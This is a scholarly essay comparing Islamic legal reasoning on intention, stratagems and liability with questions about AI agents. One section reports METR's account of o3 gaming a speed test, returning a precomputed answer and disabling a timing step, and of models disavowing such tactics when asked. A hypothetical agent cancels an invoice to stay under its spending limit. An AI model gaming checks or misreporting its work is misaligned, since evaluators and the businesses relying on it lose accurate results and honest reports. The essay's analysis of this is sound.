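Hanafi jurists let circumstances settle some ambiguous cases. If a wife has just asked for a divorce and her husband replies "you are cut off", a Hanafi judge will treat the couple as divorced even if the husband denies that he meant divorce. Shafi'i jurists do not let the circumstances replace his intention, which is consistent with al-Shafi'i's refusal to infer the purpose of a sale from its circumstances.

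Even when a husband's words are explicit, the court's judgment can sometimes differ from God's. The Arabic word for divorce also means release, so a husband who says it to his wife might claim he only meant that she was free of a rope. Al-Marghinani says the judge should not believe him, because the claim goes against the apparent meaning. If the claim is true, however, the couple are still married before God.

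Jest is a harder case, because everyone present may know that the speaker was joking. A hadith gives effect to words of marriage, divorce and the taking back of a divorced wife even when they are spoken in jest. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), a Hanbali jurist from Damascus, accepted this although he was one of the strongest advocates of judging by purpose. He reasoned that a person decides whether to speak the words, but God decides their legal effect. Someone who jokes has chosen to speak, unlike someone who talks in his sleep, so his words bind him.

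### Rebuttable and conclusive signs

These signs differ in force. The presumption that the finder of a purse means to return it is rebuttable, so it only determines who has to bring evidence. An explicit divorce formula is conclusive in court, even if the husband proves that he was joking.

Jurists also used conclusive signs where intention was not the issue. A traveller may shorten certain prayers because journeys are usually hard. He may do so even when travelling in comfort, while a porter exhausted from work in his own town may not. Hardship varies from person to person and is difficult to measure, but a judge or a worshipper can measure distance. Jurists call such a sign a *mazinna*, roughly the place where one expects to find a thing.

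If a man meant to strike his victim and used a blade, a Hanafi court seems to treat the weapon as settling that he also meant to kill. The blade does not settle whether he meant to strike that victim at all, so he can still bring evidence that he was aiming at a deer.

Jurists who treated a sign as conclusive knew it would sometimes be wrong. They accepted those errors where they thought an inquiry into the hidden fact would produce worse ones or could never be completed. The Malikis and al-Shafi'i faced the same trade-off in the law of sale and made opposite choices.

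### A loan in the form of two sales

The Qur'an (2:275) permits trade and forbids *riba*, which jurists took to include interest on a loan. A lender therefore may not lend 100 dirhams today in return for 120 in a year. But he may sell goods on credit for more than their cash price, and buy goods for cash. The buy-back sale (*bay' al-'ina*) combines these two permitted transactions.

Suppose the lender sells the borrower a roll of cloth for 120, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash.

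| Stage | Who has the cloth | Cash paid so far | Debt due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | Lender | None | None |
| After the first sale | Borrower | None | Borrower owes 120 |
| After the second sale | Lender | 100, from lender to borrower | Borrower owes 120 |

The cloth is back with its original owner, and the borrower has 100 now and owes 120 in a year, just as he would under a loan of 100 with interest of 20. The value of the cloth doesn't affect this result. Abozaid notes that the parties could use a car or a house instead, and that the article rarely changes hands in practice. The buy-back is a standard example of a *hilah* (plural *hiyal*), a legal stratagem that uses formally valid acts to reach a result the law forbids.

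The table below shows how the schools ruled on it when the seller buys the goods back directly from the first buyer, for less than the original price and before receiving any of that price.

| School or jurist | Does the arrangement stand? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shafi'is | Usually, if the first contract does not require the second | Each sale is valid on its own terms, and hidden purposes are for God to judge |
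| Abu Hanifa | No | The seller has not yet been paid, and keeps an extra sum for which he gives nothing |
| Abu Yusuf | Yes | Each sale is a valid sale |
| Malikis | No | People often use this pattern to lend at interest |
| Hanbalis | No | The sales are a cover for interest |

Modern accounts of the Hanafi position differ. *Bay' al-'Inah and Its Ruling in the Shafi'i Madhhab*, an online legal answer, reports that Abu Hanifa did not permit the buy-back, while Abozaid writes that Hanafis treated it as valid in certain cases. Both can be right, because Abu Hanifa rejected a direct buy-back before payment but allowed the seller to buy the goods from a third person who had since bought them. Al-Shaybani condemned the practice as an invention of people who live off interest. Abu Hanifa's reason for rejecting the direct buy-back doesn't depend on anyone's intention, so it would also bar a seller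 who had honestly changed his mind.

The Shafi'is were not unanimous either. القضاة and الصيفي (2016), in *بيع العينة عند الشافعية*, found that the school's jurists agreed the arrangement is void if the first sale requires the second, but disagreed about the other cases. *Bay’ al-‘Inah and Its Ruling in the Shafi’i Madhhab* cites al-Nawawi for the view that the practice is disliked, a weaker judgment than forbidden.

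Opponents of the buy-back relied on a report about 'A'isha, Muhammad's widow. A woman told 'A'isha that she had sold a slave to Zayd ibn Arqam for 800 dirhams, payable when the government stipends arrived, and had then bought the slave back for 600 in cash. 'A'isha replied that Zayd had lost the merit of fighting beside Muhammad unless he repented. Al-Shafi'i doubted the report. Even if it was genuine, he said, 'A'isha might have been objecting to the uncertain date of payment, and Zayd, also a Companion, evidently thought the deal was lawful.

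*فصل في بيان حكم بيوع الآجال*, a Maliki text on credit resales, forbids sales that lead to a prohibited result which people often seek, even if the particular parties did not seek it. This principle is called blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i'*). In one example, an owner sells goods for ten on credit and buys them back for five in cash. He has his goods again, and he has paid five now to receive ten later.

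So the Malikis, whom modern writers usually describe as looking to purpose, treated the pattern of the two sales as conclusive evidence. An honest seller who buys back his cloth because he suddenly needs it still loses the second sale. Al-Shafi'i refused to draw conclusions about a person from other people's habits. Sadique (2008), in *Early juristic approaches to the application of hiyal*, follows the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn Hajar al-'Asqalani in reducing the whole debate to how much intent matters in contracts. That fits the dispute between Shafi'is and Hanbalis well, but neither Abu Hanifa's objection nor the Maliki rule depends on what the parties intended.

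### The case against stratagems

According to *Characteristic features of Sharīʿah*, supporters of stratagems developed a substantial literature on them. The Hanafis were most closely associated with this literature. Many of the stratagems were harmless, such as ways for a man to escape a rash oath without breaking it. Their defenders could cite Qur'an 38:44, where God tells Job to keep an oath by striking with a bundle of grass.

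The defenders also cited a hadith in which a man told Muhammad that he had been exchanging two measures of poor dates for one measure of good ones, which breaks the rules on riba. Muhammad told him to sell the poor dates for silver and buy the good ones with the silver. The man could end up with the same dates as he had through the direct exchange, but the two sales made the transaction lawful. If that was acceptable, they argued, a pair of valid sales should not become void because the parties want the result.

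Ibn al-Qayyim answered that Muhammad had meant two real sales. The man was to sell his dates on the market and could then buy from anyone, with no understanding that the silver would go straight back to the same trader. In the buy-back sale, neither party wants the cloth, and both know from the start that it will return to the seller.

His teacher Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) had used an example from marriage law. A woman whose husband has divorced her three times may not remarry him until she has been married to someone else. Some couples found a man who would marry her and quickly divorce her so that she could return to her first husband. Muhammad cursed both that man and the first husband. Ibn Taymiyya argued that the second marriage could look exactly like any other, so only its purpose explains the curse. Many Shafi'is replied that the curse proves the men sinned, not that the marriage was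 void. They upheld the marriage if the contract did not mention the divorce.

Ibn al-Qayyim developed the case against stratagems at length in his *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in*, a work on how jurists should reason and give rulings. *Pemikiran Ibn Qayyim Al Jauziyah tentang hilah dan implikasinya dalam fikih* reports that he regarded a stratagem as an attempt to deceive God and thought the habit weakened people's willingness to follow the law at all. He compared God to a physician, who keeps a patient away from the causes of a disease as well as the disease itself. God forbade interest because of the harm it does, and the borrower who owes 120 for 100 suffers the same harm whether or not the deal involved a roll of cloth.

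But Ibn al-Qayyim did not want judges to investigate people's private thoughts. He wrote that the law attaches no consequences to a thought that no word or deed reveals, or to words alone when the speaker is known not to have meant them. His position is therefore compatible with Muhammad's rebuke to Usama, who could only guess what the dead man believed. In the case of the cloth, anyone can observe it changing hands and coming back.

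Maliki and Hanbali jurists applied a similar limit to other contracts. *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation* reports that they void a contract for one party's unlawful purpose only if the other party knows of that purpose or has strong evidence of it. A farmer's sale of grapes to a stranger is valid even if the stranger makes wine from them, but the sale is void if the farmer knows the buyer is a winemaker.

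### What each side fears

Al-Shafi'i's side feared that judges would mistake their suspicions for knowledge. A trader with a bad reputation could then have his honest contracts voided, and nobody could rely on a sale until a judge had approved of the reasons for it. Ibn al-Qayyim's side feared that anyone with a good adviser could meet the law's formal requirements while defeating its purpose. For example, *zakat*, the annual alms tax, is due on wealth a person has owned for a year. A man could avoid it by giving everything to his wife in the eleventh month and receiving it back in the next, every year. Because each gift would be valid, he would never owe the tax, and the poor would get nothing from him.

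Jurists had ways of reducing both risks. Article 3 of the Majalla requires judges to give effect in contracts to "intention and meaning and not to words and phrases", which is surprising in a code based on Hanafi law. Zakariyah lists the same maxim as a question about whether intention and meaning count, or words and forms. The rule is less radical than it sounds, because in the code's example the judge can find the purpose in the terms of the agreement without guessing. A man sells his house for 1,000 on the condition that he gets it back when he returns the money. The Majalla treats this as a pledge, so the house is security for a debt.

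Modern Islamic banks have revived the dispute, with larger sums involved. Abozaid describes a form of home finance used in Malaysia. A customer who wants a house worth 100,000 ringgit pays 10,000 of the price and sells the house to the bank for 90,000 in cash, which goes to the developer. The bank immediately sells it back to him for 130,000, payable over five years. The customer then owes 130,000 for an advance of 90,000, and Abozaid sees hardly any difference between this arrangement and an ordinary mortgage.

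The Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's central bank approved the buy-back sale in 2010, citing al-Shafi'i. The council requires separate documents signed at different times, with no promise to resell. *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation* argues that this undermines the appeal to al-Shafi'i. He let the two sales stand because there was no evidence that they were connected, but a national standard that sets out both steps in order is itself evidence of a connection. This is a good objection because it relies on a published document and doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions.

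Busari, Zakariyah and Mikail (2026), in *Ḥīlah (stratagem) and its implications on contemporary Islamic financial contracts*, report that scholars remain deeply divided, and that the divide has grown as the paperwork has moved further from its economic effect. The limits they discuss include independent contracts and real risk in the asset. The second would matter for the roll of cloth. If the lender bore the risk of the cloth burning between the sales, he would be trading in cloth at least to that extent.

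### An AI agent that alters its test

AI developers have a version of this problem when an agent meets the measured conditions of a task without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a piece of code run faster, and a scoring program checked the answer and timed the run. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own and disabled a step that the timing depended on, instead of writing faster code. METR also found that models disavowed this kind of tactic when asked about it.

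The comparison with a stratagem (hilah) is only an analogy, and it depends on what the instructions allowed. In a hilah, every step is permitted. If nobody had told o3 to leave the timer alone, its run resembles the buy-back sale, with each condition met and the purpose defeated. If the instructions forbade touching the timer, the agent broke a rule, and there is no need to discuss its purpose.

Even al-Shafi'i's approach would not oblige METR to accept the result, because the task openly asked for faster code. The agent failed on the stated terms, so nobody has to speculate about a hidden aim. The score was only a sign of speed, in the sense of article 68. Evaluators can reject the pass after reading the code only if they treat that sign as rebuttable, because a conclusive sign would oblige them to accept a slow program as fast.

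A rule modelled on the Maliki one would fail every run in which an agent changes the scoring program, whatever the agent was trying to do. It would be easy to apply and need no evidence about the agent's aims. It would also fail an agent that had found a broken timer and repaired it, just as the Maliki rule applies even to the honest seller. That error usually does less harm in an evaluation than in a sale, because the evaluator can restore the original test and run the task again.

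## The view that an AI agent has no legal intention and people must answer for it

METR could reject o3's result without deciding whether the model was to blame. Most Muslim jurists who have written about AI would say it could not be, because a machine has no intention that the law recognizes. They would hold only people responsible for the harm it does.

The best evidence that this is the majority view comes from a meeting in Doha in May 2025, where the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, discussed AI. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thirty-three papers that muftis and academics from twenty countries wrote for it. Eight papers dealt mainly with legal capacity, and all eight denied that an AI system is a *mukallaf*, someone whom God's commands bind.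 The contributors were established figures writing for an official body, so bolder views may be more common elsewhere. But *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about Islamic banks, holding that accountable people or institutions remain responsible when software sells assets or rebalances a portfolio without a person approving each trade.

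### Legal capacity and its stages

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude* (2025), from the same session, defines legal capacity (*ahliyyah*) as a person's competence to bear rights and obligations and to act validly. Jurists divide it into two kinds. Capacity for rights and duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) belongs to every living human being, including a newborn who inherits a house. Capacity to act (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) is fitness to perform legally valid acts, such as praying, selling or confessing. This capacity requires a mind that can understand God's commands and a body that can carry them out.

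A person acquires the two at different times.

| Stage | Rights and duties | Acts that count in law |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth | Can inherit and receive bequests, but owes nothing | None |
| Birth to discernment, conventionally at seven | Can own property and owe compensation for damage | None |
| Discernment to puberty | As before | Can accept a gift but not give property away; in Hanafi law, can buy and sell if a guardian approves |
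| From puberty, with a sound mind | Full | Full, though a guardian may hold back property until the young person can manage it |

The Shafi'is are stricter about the third stage and do not accept a child's sale even with the guardian's approval.

Illness can reduce or remove a person's capacity to act. Under the Academy's resolution, adults lose this capacity if they lose the ability to understand, to discern or to control their actions, and have a reduced capacity if those abilities are only impaired. The test for human beings is therefore what a person can do. Psychiatrists assess the illness and a court decides.

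Reason matters because a command is no use to someone who cannot understand it. The usual authority is a hadith in which "the pen is lifted" from a sleeper until he wakes, a child until puberty and an insane person until he recovers his reason, meaning that no sins are recorded against them. Capacity for rights and duties depends instead on *dhimmah*, a sort of account attached to each person that holds what he owes and what others owe him. Hanafi theorists traced *dhimmah* to the covenant in the Qur'an (7:172), in which all the descendants of Adam acknowledge God as their Lord. In their view, even an infant's ability to owe money therefore comes from a relationship with God.

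According to Ashaari and colleagues, the eight papers find that AI has no sound reason, free will or moral awareness, and therefore no dhimmah. It lacks both kinds of capacity.

### From missing capacity to missing intention

On this view, an intention changes the legal effect of an act only if the doer could understand the law and choose whether to follow it. An AI system can't do this in the sense that fiqh requires, so a judge has nothing to treat as *niyyah* or *qasd*, whatever happens inside the system. Ashaari and colleagues add that it has no *rida* (consent) either. This is a problem for contracts, because nobody consents to a sale at the moment software concludes it by itself. Zulkepli and colleagues raise the same difficulty. One answer is that the bank consented in advance when it started the software. This works better for a trade within a fixed price range than for one that nobody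 had in mind.

*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) offers a theological version of this view, taken mostly from the Mu'tazilites, a school that emerged from early debates over human responsibility and divine punishment. The Mu'tazilites held that people produce their own acts, since God would otherwise be unjust to punish them. 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), who systematised the school's thought, pointed out that we praise people for kindness and blame them for wrongdoing, but do neither for their looks. He defined a responsible agent as a living being with power, knowledge and will, who can make an act happen in one way rather than another. *Kalām, Humans and AI* concludes that AI systems only simulate this kind of agency. They produce outputs that look like decisions, but have no reason in the moral and spiritual sense, no soul and no intention, and better performance would not supply them.

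The conclusion is open to challenge because some of 'Abd al-Jabbar's conditions, such as being able to make an act happen in one way rather than another, describe abilities that researchers could test for in a machine. The paper also accepts that AI can "originate" things, though not create them as God does, and the Mu'tazilites valued origination in human action. The conclusion depends mostly on the conditions of life and a duty to God, which are harder for a machine to meet.

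Many Sunni jurists followed the rival Ash'arite theology, in which God creates every act and a human being merely "acquires" it. They would not need the Mu'tazilite argument, because for them a duty exists because revelation imposes it, and revelation imposes none on software. A responsible being need not be human, since the Qur'an also addresses the jinn (51:56), but a jurist could not add a new kind of responsible being simply because it behaved intelligently.

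An agent may still direct its acts at results. Writers on AI have gone back to older cases to see how jurists deal with harm done by things and beings that cannot answer for it.

### The knife in the killer's hand

عبد المجيد (Abd al-Majid, 2024), in *أثر الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الجناية على النفس والمال*, writes that someone who directs a robot to kill a person with a weapon that usually kills has killed deliberately and faces retaliation. If the robot kills because of a technical fault, against the controller's wishes, it is a mistaken killing. A controller who sends a robot to steal bears both the punishment and the cost. Farhan (2025), in *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Jordan's state fatwa body, the Ifta Department, compares a robot directed to kill to a knife in the killer's hand.

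This account fits a person who uses a machine to get a result they want, but it fits the cancelled payment much less well. The company told its agent to stay under a monthly limit, and the agent found its own way of doing so. Unlike a man who means to wound someone with a knife, the people at the company did not mean to cancel that invoice.

Farhan is aware of the problem and writes early in the article that such a machine is not a mere tool, because its makers gave it the ability to make certain decisions. But on compensation, Farhan says that the operator or the programmer pays and that the machine is a mere tool. These statements are consistent if "tool" means only something that cannot owe money, but the second is hard to accept as a description of how the harm came about.

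Abd al-Majid takes the stricter view that even an autonomous robot is best treated like any other lifeless thing. But under the study's rule for self-driving cars, whoever is at fault is responsible, which may be the passenger, the manufacturer or the company that rented out the car. The analogy with a knife no longer fits here, because nobody is wielding the car.

### The animal, and the whale

Under Article 94 of the Majalla, nobody is liable for harm an animal does of its own accord. The article repeats a hadith in which Muhammad called such harm *jubar*, meaning that nobody owes anything for it.

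The exceptions matter more in practice. Farhan lists exceptions for people who ride, lead or drive the animal and for people who strike, prod or frighten it. Under other articles of the Majalla, a rider on a public road pays for what his animal hits with its head or forefeet, but not for a kick with the hind legs, which he can't see or prevent. An owner must also pay if he watches his animal eat a neighbour's crops and does nothing, or if he lets loose a bull known to gore people after someone has warned him about it.

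Two of the Doha papers compare AI to a riding animal and would make the owner or operator pay for the harm it causes. This comparison fits the invoice agent better than the knife comparison does, because a mule picks its own path and the rider is liable for what he could have controlled. Similarly, the company could have required a person to approve every cancellation. Because nobody designs an animal, the animal rules don't cover developers, whose choices shape what an agent does for every customer, so three of the papers address developers separately. They make the developer pay for harm caused by a defect in the system, and the user pay for harm caused by carelessness or ignorance.

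Farhan takes a second animal case from a Hanbali work on legal theory. If one man throws another from a height and a third man cuts him in two with a sword as he falls, the swordsman is liable. But if a man throws another into water deep enough to drown him and a whale swallows him, the thrower is liable, because a whale cannot be. Farhan compares the machine to the whale, since neither has legal capacity.

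But the thrower had already done something deadly, since his victim would probably have drowned even without the whale. Under al-Nawawi's manual of Shafi'i law, he faces retaliation in that case, but not if the water was too shallow to drown anyone. Commentators on the manual say that in shallow water he owes blood money, unless he knew the whale was there. A company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices has at most done the equivalent of throwing its suppliers into shallow water. The whale case explains why liability moves back to a person, but that person's blame still depends on what he did and knew.

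### The child and the insane person

Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali jurists generally class a killing by a child or an insane person as a mistake, even if the killer plainly meant it. The killer's kin group pays the lighter blood money, as it would if a hunter shot at a deer and killed a person by accident. The stronger Shafi'i view is that a child old enough for discernment can kill deliberately. Such a child does not face retaliation but owes the heavier blood money from his own property.

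On either view the child may well have had an aim. A ten-year-old who waits behind a door with a knife has directed an act at a result. The jurists who call the act a mistake are deciding its legal consequences, not describing what was in his mind. This complicates the majority view of AI when its supporters say that a machine has no qasd at all. A lack of legal capacity would explain why a court gives no effect to an agent's aim, but the child's case shows that someone can lack the legal capacity to act and still have an aim.

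The analogy also suggests an order in which people might pay. When an adult tells a child to kill someone, Hanafi jurists have the child's kin group pay the blood money and then recover it from the adult's kin group. Similarly, the company could pay the supplier first and then claim against the developer if a defect was the cause. But an AI agent, unlike a child, has no kin group or property and will not grow up, so the analogy leaves open who should pay in the kin group's place.

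### The slave licensed to trade

Jurists wrote in societies that kept slaves, and their rules on slavery are of interest here only as history. A master could license a slave to trade. The slave then bought and sold on his own judgement, and other merchants could hold him to his contracts. In Hanafi law a licence for one kind of trade covered every kind, so a merchant did not have to find out what the master had privately allowed. Shafi'i jurists limited the slave to the terms of the licence.

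If the business failed, Hanafi jurists let the creditors claim the trading stock and then force the sale of the slave, unless the master paid the debts. Shafi'i jurists limited creditors to the stock and the slave's earnings, and the slave owed the rest if he was ever freed. Both schools largely protected the master's own wealth.

This case most resembles an AI agent that makes deals for a company. If the agent had promised to pay the supplier on Friday, a rule like the Hanafi one would let the supplier rely on that promise, whatever the company's private instructions were. But the slave was a human being with reason, who prayed, could sin and could be executed for murder. The law restricted what he could own without denying that he had intentions, so his case can't support the claim that an AI agent has none. The Hanafi remedy would also be worth little to a supplier, because a company that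 handed over its copy of a model could run another.

### Resolution 258 and limited personality

The Academy did not adopt any of these analogies. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the presumption that developing and using AI is lawful, and attaches six conditions:

- its purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful
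- it must bring benefit and prevent harm
- it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols
- it must protect information, rights and freedoms
- it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the state
- its use must be honest, documented and transparent

None of the conditions concerns what a system intends, and the resolution doesn't say who pays when a system causes harm. The Academy only recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality. That is more cautious than the eight papers on legal capacity, which had all denied that AI is a responsible subject.

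The Academy does not appear to have ruled on the question since. Fatwa boards from several countries met in Istanbul in November 2026, but their closing declaration addressed a different issue. According to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026), the boards warned against treating AI applications as an authority for fatwas.

A minority of jurists are open to giving AI some legal status. Ashaari and colleagues describe a paper, apparently by the Malaysian scholar Muhammad Akram Laldin, that sets out three possibilities: AI has no capacity, it has a limited capacity for rights and duties, or it might one day have a capacity to act in particular settings. The paper calls for jurists, engineers and lawyers to study the question together. In the meantime, it would spread responsibility in layers over the people who create, own and use a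 system. Another paper, apparently by Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India, cautiously proposes making AI a legal entity. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, by an author at Al-Azhar University in Cairo, treats AI systems as tools for now but finds no juristic obstacle to giving them a limited capacity or a "financial personality" later.

These proposals have a precedent in fiqh, which already lets an endowment (*waqf*) hold property and incur debts through its administrator, though nobody thinks that an endowment has intentions. An AI agent with a financial personality could similarly own a fund from which the supplier recovered the lost payment, while a court continued to ignore the agent's aims. Only Laldin's third possibility concerns the agent's own acts, and the paper excludes from it matters that require intention and moral awareness.

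Ashaari and colleagues object that a company has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, whereas an AI system depends on people throughout. A legislature could answer this objection by requiring every agent to have a named person behind it. But if that person is available to pay, the agent's legal personality adds little except a cap on liability, and a company could keep the agent's fund small so that suppliers recover less. The case for legal personality is strongest where the people behind an agent are hard to find or tell apart.

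### Harm that nobody foresaw

At a conference on Islamic law in Makassar, Indonesia, in September 2026, Narong Hasanee of Fatoni University in Thailand asked who is responsible when an autonomous system makes an error, and how Islamic law should regard a system that has no religious duties, moral obligations or intention (Republika, *Ijab Kabul Dilakukan Mesin, Bagaimana Fikih Islam Menjawab Fenomena AI?*, 2026).

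There may be cases where nobody is responsible, which writers on AI ethics call a responsibility gap. Suppose the developer tested the invoice agent thoroughly, and the company set sensible limits and read the logs. The agent then cancels the supplier's payment for a reason that neither could have predicted. The agent has no capacity, and neither the developer nor the company was careless. One of the Doha papers, on medicine, holds that doctors and hospitals are not responsible for what goes wrong with AI if they were not negligent. By the same reasoning, the supplier would bear the loss here.

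Farhan thinks compensation, unlike punishment, is straightforward. The article cites a rule in Jordan's civil code that whoever does harm must make it good, even if he lacks discernment. But this rule makes the doer pay, and if the doer is a machine with no property, another rule must move the debt to the operator or the programmer. The whale case could provide that rule. Farhan also mentions a court outside Jordan that ordered an airline to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. The court rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It did not apply fiqh, but it reached the conclusion Farhan wants.

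The jurists' rules on keeping animals are a better reply. In one hadith, a camel belonging to al-Bara' ibn 'Azib got into a garden and ruined it. Muhammad ruled that people must guard their gardens by day and that owners must pay for what their animals damage at night. Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists follow this ruling. The owner is liable if he was responsible for watching the animal at the time, even if nobody shows that he knew what it would do. The Hanafis disagree and hold that the owner owes nothing, day or night, if the animal got out by itself.

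For AI, this would mean deciding in advance who must watch an agent and when. If the agent pays bills overnight while the supplier's office is closed, the company is much better placed than the supplier to notice a wrong cancellation before it does damage. The company would have to pay for the damage because it failed to keep watch, even if no one expected this particular cancellation.

The more broadly one describes the danger, the more of the gap this closes. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that this agent would cancel this invoice for this reason. But everyone who deploys such agents knows that they sometimes do things nobody asked for, just as the owner of the goring bull knows that it gores but not whom it will gore next. If that general knowledge counts as a warning, the company is nearly always liable, and its duty of care becomes almost a guarantee. If it doesn't, some suppliers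 will go unpaid.

Jurists did not regard that as absurd. The hadith about animals also makes deaths in wells and mines *jubar*, and a trained physician who follows accepted practice owes nothing when his patient dies. But they would probably have found it strange for a company to profit from sending an animal out among strangers and then say that nobody was in control of it.

### Correcting a child and retraining a model

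Even if an AI agent cannot be guilty, its developer may want to change how it behaves. Retraining does this by adjusting the numbers inside a model until it acts differently. Fiqh also has a practice meant to change behaviour without assuming guilt. A hadith tells parents to teach their children to pray at seven and to discipline them by beating at ten if they do not pray, although a child of ten does not yet sin by missing a prayer.

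The Hanafi jurist al-Kasani explained that a child with discernment may receive discretionary chastisement as correction (*ta'dib*), but not as punishment. He excluded infants and the insane because correction does not benefit them. Chastisement depends on whether the child can learn from it, regardless of guilt.

Retraining a model is similar in that it looks to future conduct and needs no finding of blame. It would make sense to retrain the invoice agent whether it had mistaken the invoice for a duplicate or cancelled it to stay under the limit, though the two faults would need different retraining. But a child has to understand what he did wrong, and correction is supposed to prepare him to answer for himself later. Retraining is more like repairing a tool in that the model does not have to understand its fault and will never answer for itself.

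The hunting dog may be a closer parallel, though the comparison with AI has no juristic authority behind it. The Qur'an (5:4) lets Muslims eat what trained hunting animals catch for them. Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils counted a dog as trained once it had caught game three times without eating any, while Abu Hanifa left the judgement to people who knew dogs. A dog that starts eating its catch again loses its status. Nobody blames the dog or has to explain anything to it. The hunter relies on the dog because of its record, and has to stop when that record changes.

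Muhammad explained this rule by saying that the hunter should leave game the dog has eaten from, for fear that the dog caught it only for itself. The dog has no legal capacity and nobody will hold it to account, but the hunter's permission to eat the game still depends on whether the dog's behaviour suggests it was hunting for him or for itself.

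## The view that harm should be compensated whatever was intended

If the dog kills a neighbour's chickens, the neighbour will probably want to know who pays, not whom it was hunting for. Some jurists and lawyers look at AI agents in the same way. They think the aim behind a loss should make no difference to whether the person who lost money gets it back. Fiqh supports a good deal of this view. A person who destroys another's property by his own act must pay for it even if he meant no harm. But a person who only makes the loss possible has to pay only if a further condition is met, and with an AI agent it is often unclear whether its user did the damage or only made it possible.

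### Direct and indirect harm in the Majalla

Under article 92 of the Majalla, a person must make good any loss his act causes, even if he did not act intentionally. *Objective Liability in the Jordanian Civil Code and Islamic Jurisprudence* cites two later articles that apply the rule. A man who stumbles and breaks someone's property owes compensation (article 913), and so does a man who damages it because he believes it is his own (article 914). The owner has lost the same thing in either case, and jurists treated the harmful act itself as enough for liability.

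The chapter on *Wrongful Appropriation and Destruction* illustrates the difference between a direct agent and an indirect cause. If someone cuts the cord of a hanging lamp and the lamp falls and breaks, he has destroyed the cord directly but the lamp only indirectly, because the fall came between his act and the damage. Under article 93, a person who causes damage indirectly has to pay for it only if he acted intentionally.

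Article 90 applies the maxim from homicide that the direct agent is responsible rather than the indirect cause. If one man digs a well and another drives someone's animal into it, the man who drove the animal is responsible. Similarly, under Article 89, the person who carries out an act is responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless the order amounted to compulsion. If an AI agent counted as a person, almost no one who gave it instructions would be responsible under Article 89 for what it did.

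Stanford Law School's *Civil Responsibility* (2018) describes the Majalla as "less a legal code than a digest of opinion", with provisions that tend to be highly specific. Articles 89 to 93 are unusually general, so it is safer to read them, especially article 93, together with the detailed cases later in the code.

### Intent or wrongful conduct

Taken literally, article 93 would free many careless people from liability, because its word *ta'ammud* means acting deliberately. A man who digs a well in a public road rarely wants anyone's animal to fall into it, yet jurists held him liable. The reason is in article 924, which uses a similar-looking word, *ta'addi* (transgression, or wrongful conduct). Under that article, someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only if he did something he had no right to do, such as digging an unauthorised well. Modern writers still disagree about whether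 the condition is intent, wrongful conduct or either one.

Article 923 suggests that either intent or wrongful conduct can satisfy the condition for liability. If the noise of a hunter's gun frightens someone's animal, and it bolts and breaks a leg, the hunter owes nothing, since he was entitled to hunt. But if he fired in order to frighten the animal, he pays. Liability therefore requires an aim to cause harm when the act is lawful in itself, but not when it is already wrongful, as with the well in the road.

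Jurists also disagree about what makes conduct wrongful. According to *Objective Liability*, some count any infringement of another person's rights as wrongful, while others ask whether the person had no right to perform the act. The first approach puts someone who causes harm indirectly in nearly the same position as someone who causes it directly, because almost every loss infringes someone's rights.

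Carelessness can make a lawful activity wrongful too. IslamQA, a website that publishes religious rulings, gives the example of a man who digs a well in his own courtyard. He is liable if he leaves it dangerous to passers-by, because he had a duty to maintain it. Article 91 of the Majalla, by contrast, denies compensation when an animal falls into a well that someone dug on his own land.

### Ten thousand dollars in the wrong account

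Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent, bought from a developer, to pay a dentist's bills. The agent sends 10,000 dollars of the dentist's money to a stranger instead of a supplier. The stranger must return the money, but he has spent it and has nothing left, so the dentist can recover only from the firm or the developer. In practice, contracts would probably settle much of this. Without them, the result under the Majalla depends on how the agent is classified. Applying the Majalla here is an analogy, and no juristic ruling supports it.

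If the AI agent is an instrument like a keyboard, the firm made the payment, just as a clerk who mistypes an account number sends the money himself. The firm is then the direct agent and owes the dentist 10,000 dollars under article 92, however carefully it chose and supervised the software. The developer is at most an indirect cause, like the man who dug the well, so article 90 exempts it from liability.

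If the agent counts as an actor in its own right, its decision comes between the firm's instructions and the loss, so the firm and the developer are both indirect causes. Article 90 would then make the agent alone responsible, and the dentist would get nothing because the agent owns nothing. Even if responsibility passes back to people, as in the case of the whale, the firm and the developer are still indirect causes, so the dentist still has to satisfy the further condition.

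| How a judge sees the AI agent | Condition for liability | Does the firm pay? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instrument of the firm | None for the firm | Yes, even if it was careful | No |
| An intervening actor | Intent to cause the loss | No | No |
| An intervening actor | Intent or wrongful conduct | Only if it did something wrongful, such as ignoring warnings | Only if it did something wrongful, such as selling software with a known fault |

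The loss, the software and everyone's behaviour are the same in all three rows. A careful firm owes 10,000 dollars in the first row and nothing in the others, while a careless developer is better off in the first row than in the third. The firm therefore has a reason to stress how independently the agent works, and the developer has a reason to call it a tool that the firm controlled.

Hanafi jurists had a similar disagreement over whether a man who opens someone else's birdcage is liable if the bird flies away. Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf held that he owes nothing, because the bird left by its own choice. Al-Shaybani held him liable, because birds fly out of open cages and the law gives no weight to a bird's choice. Many Shafi'is held him liable if the bird flew out at once, but not if it sat there for a while first.

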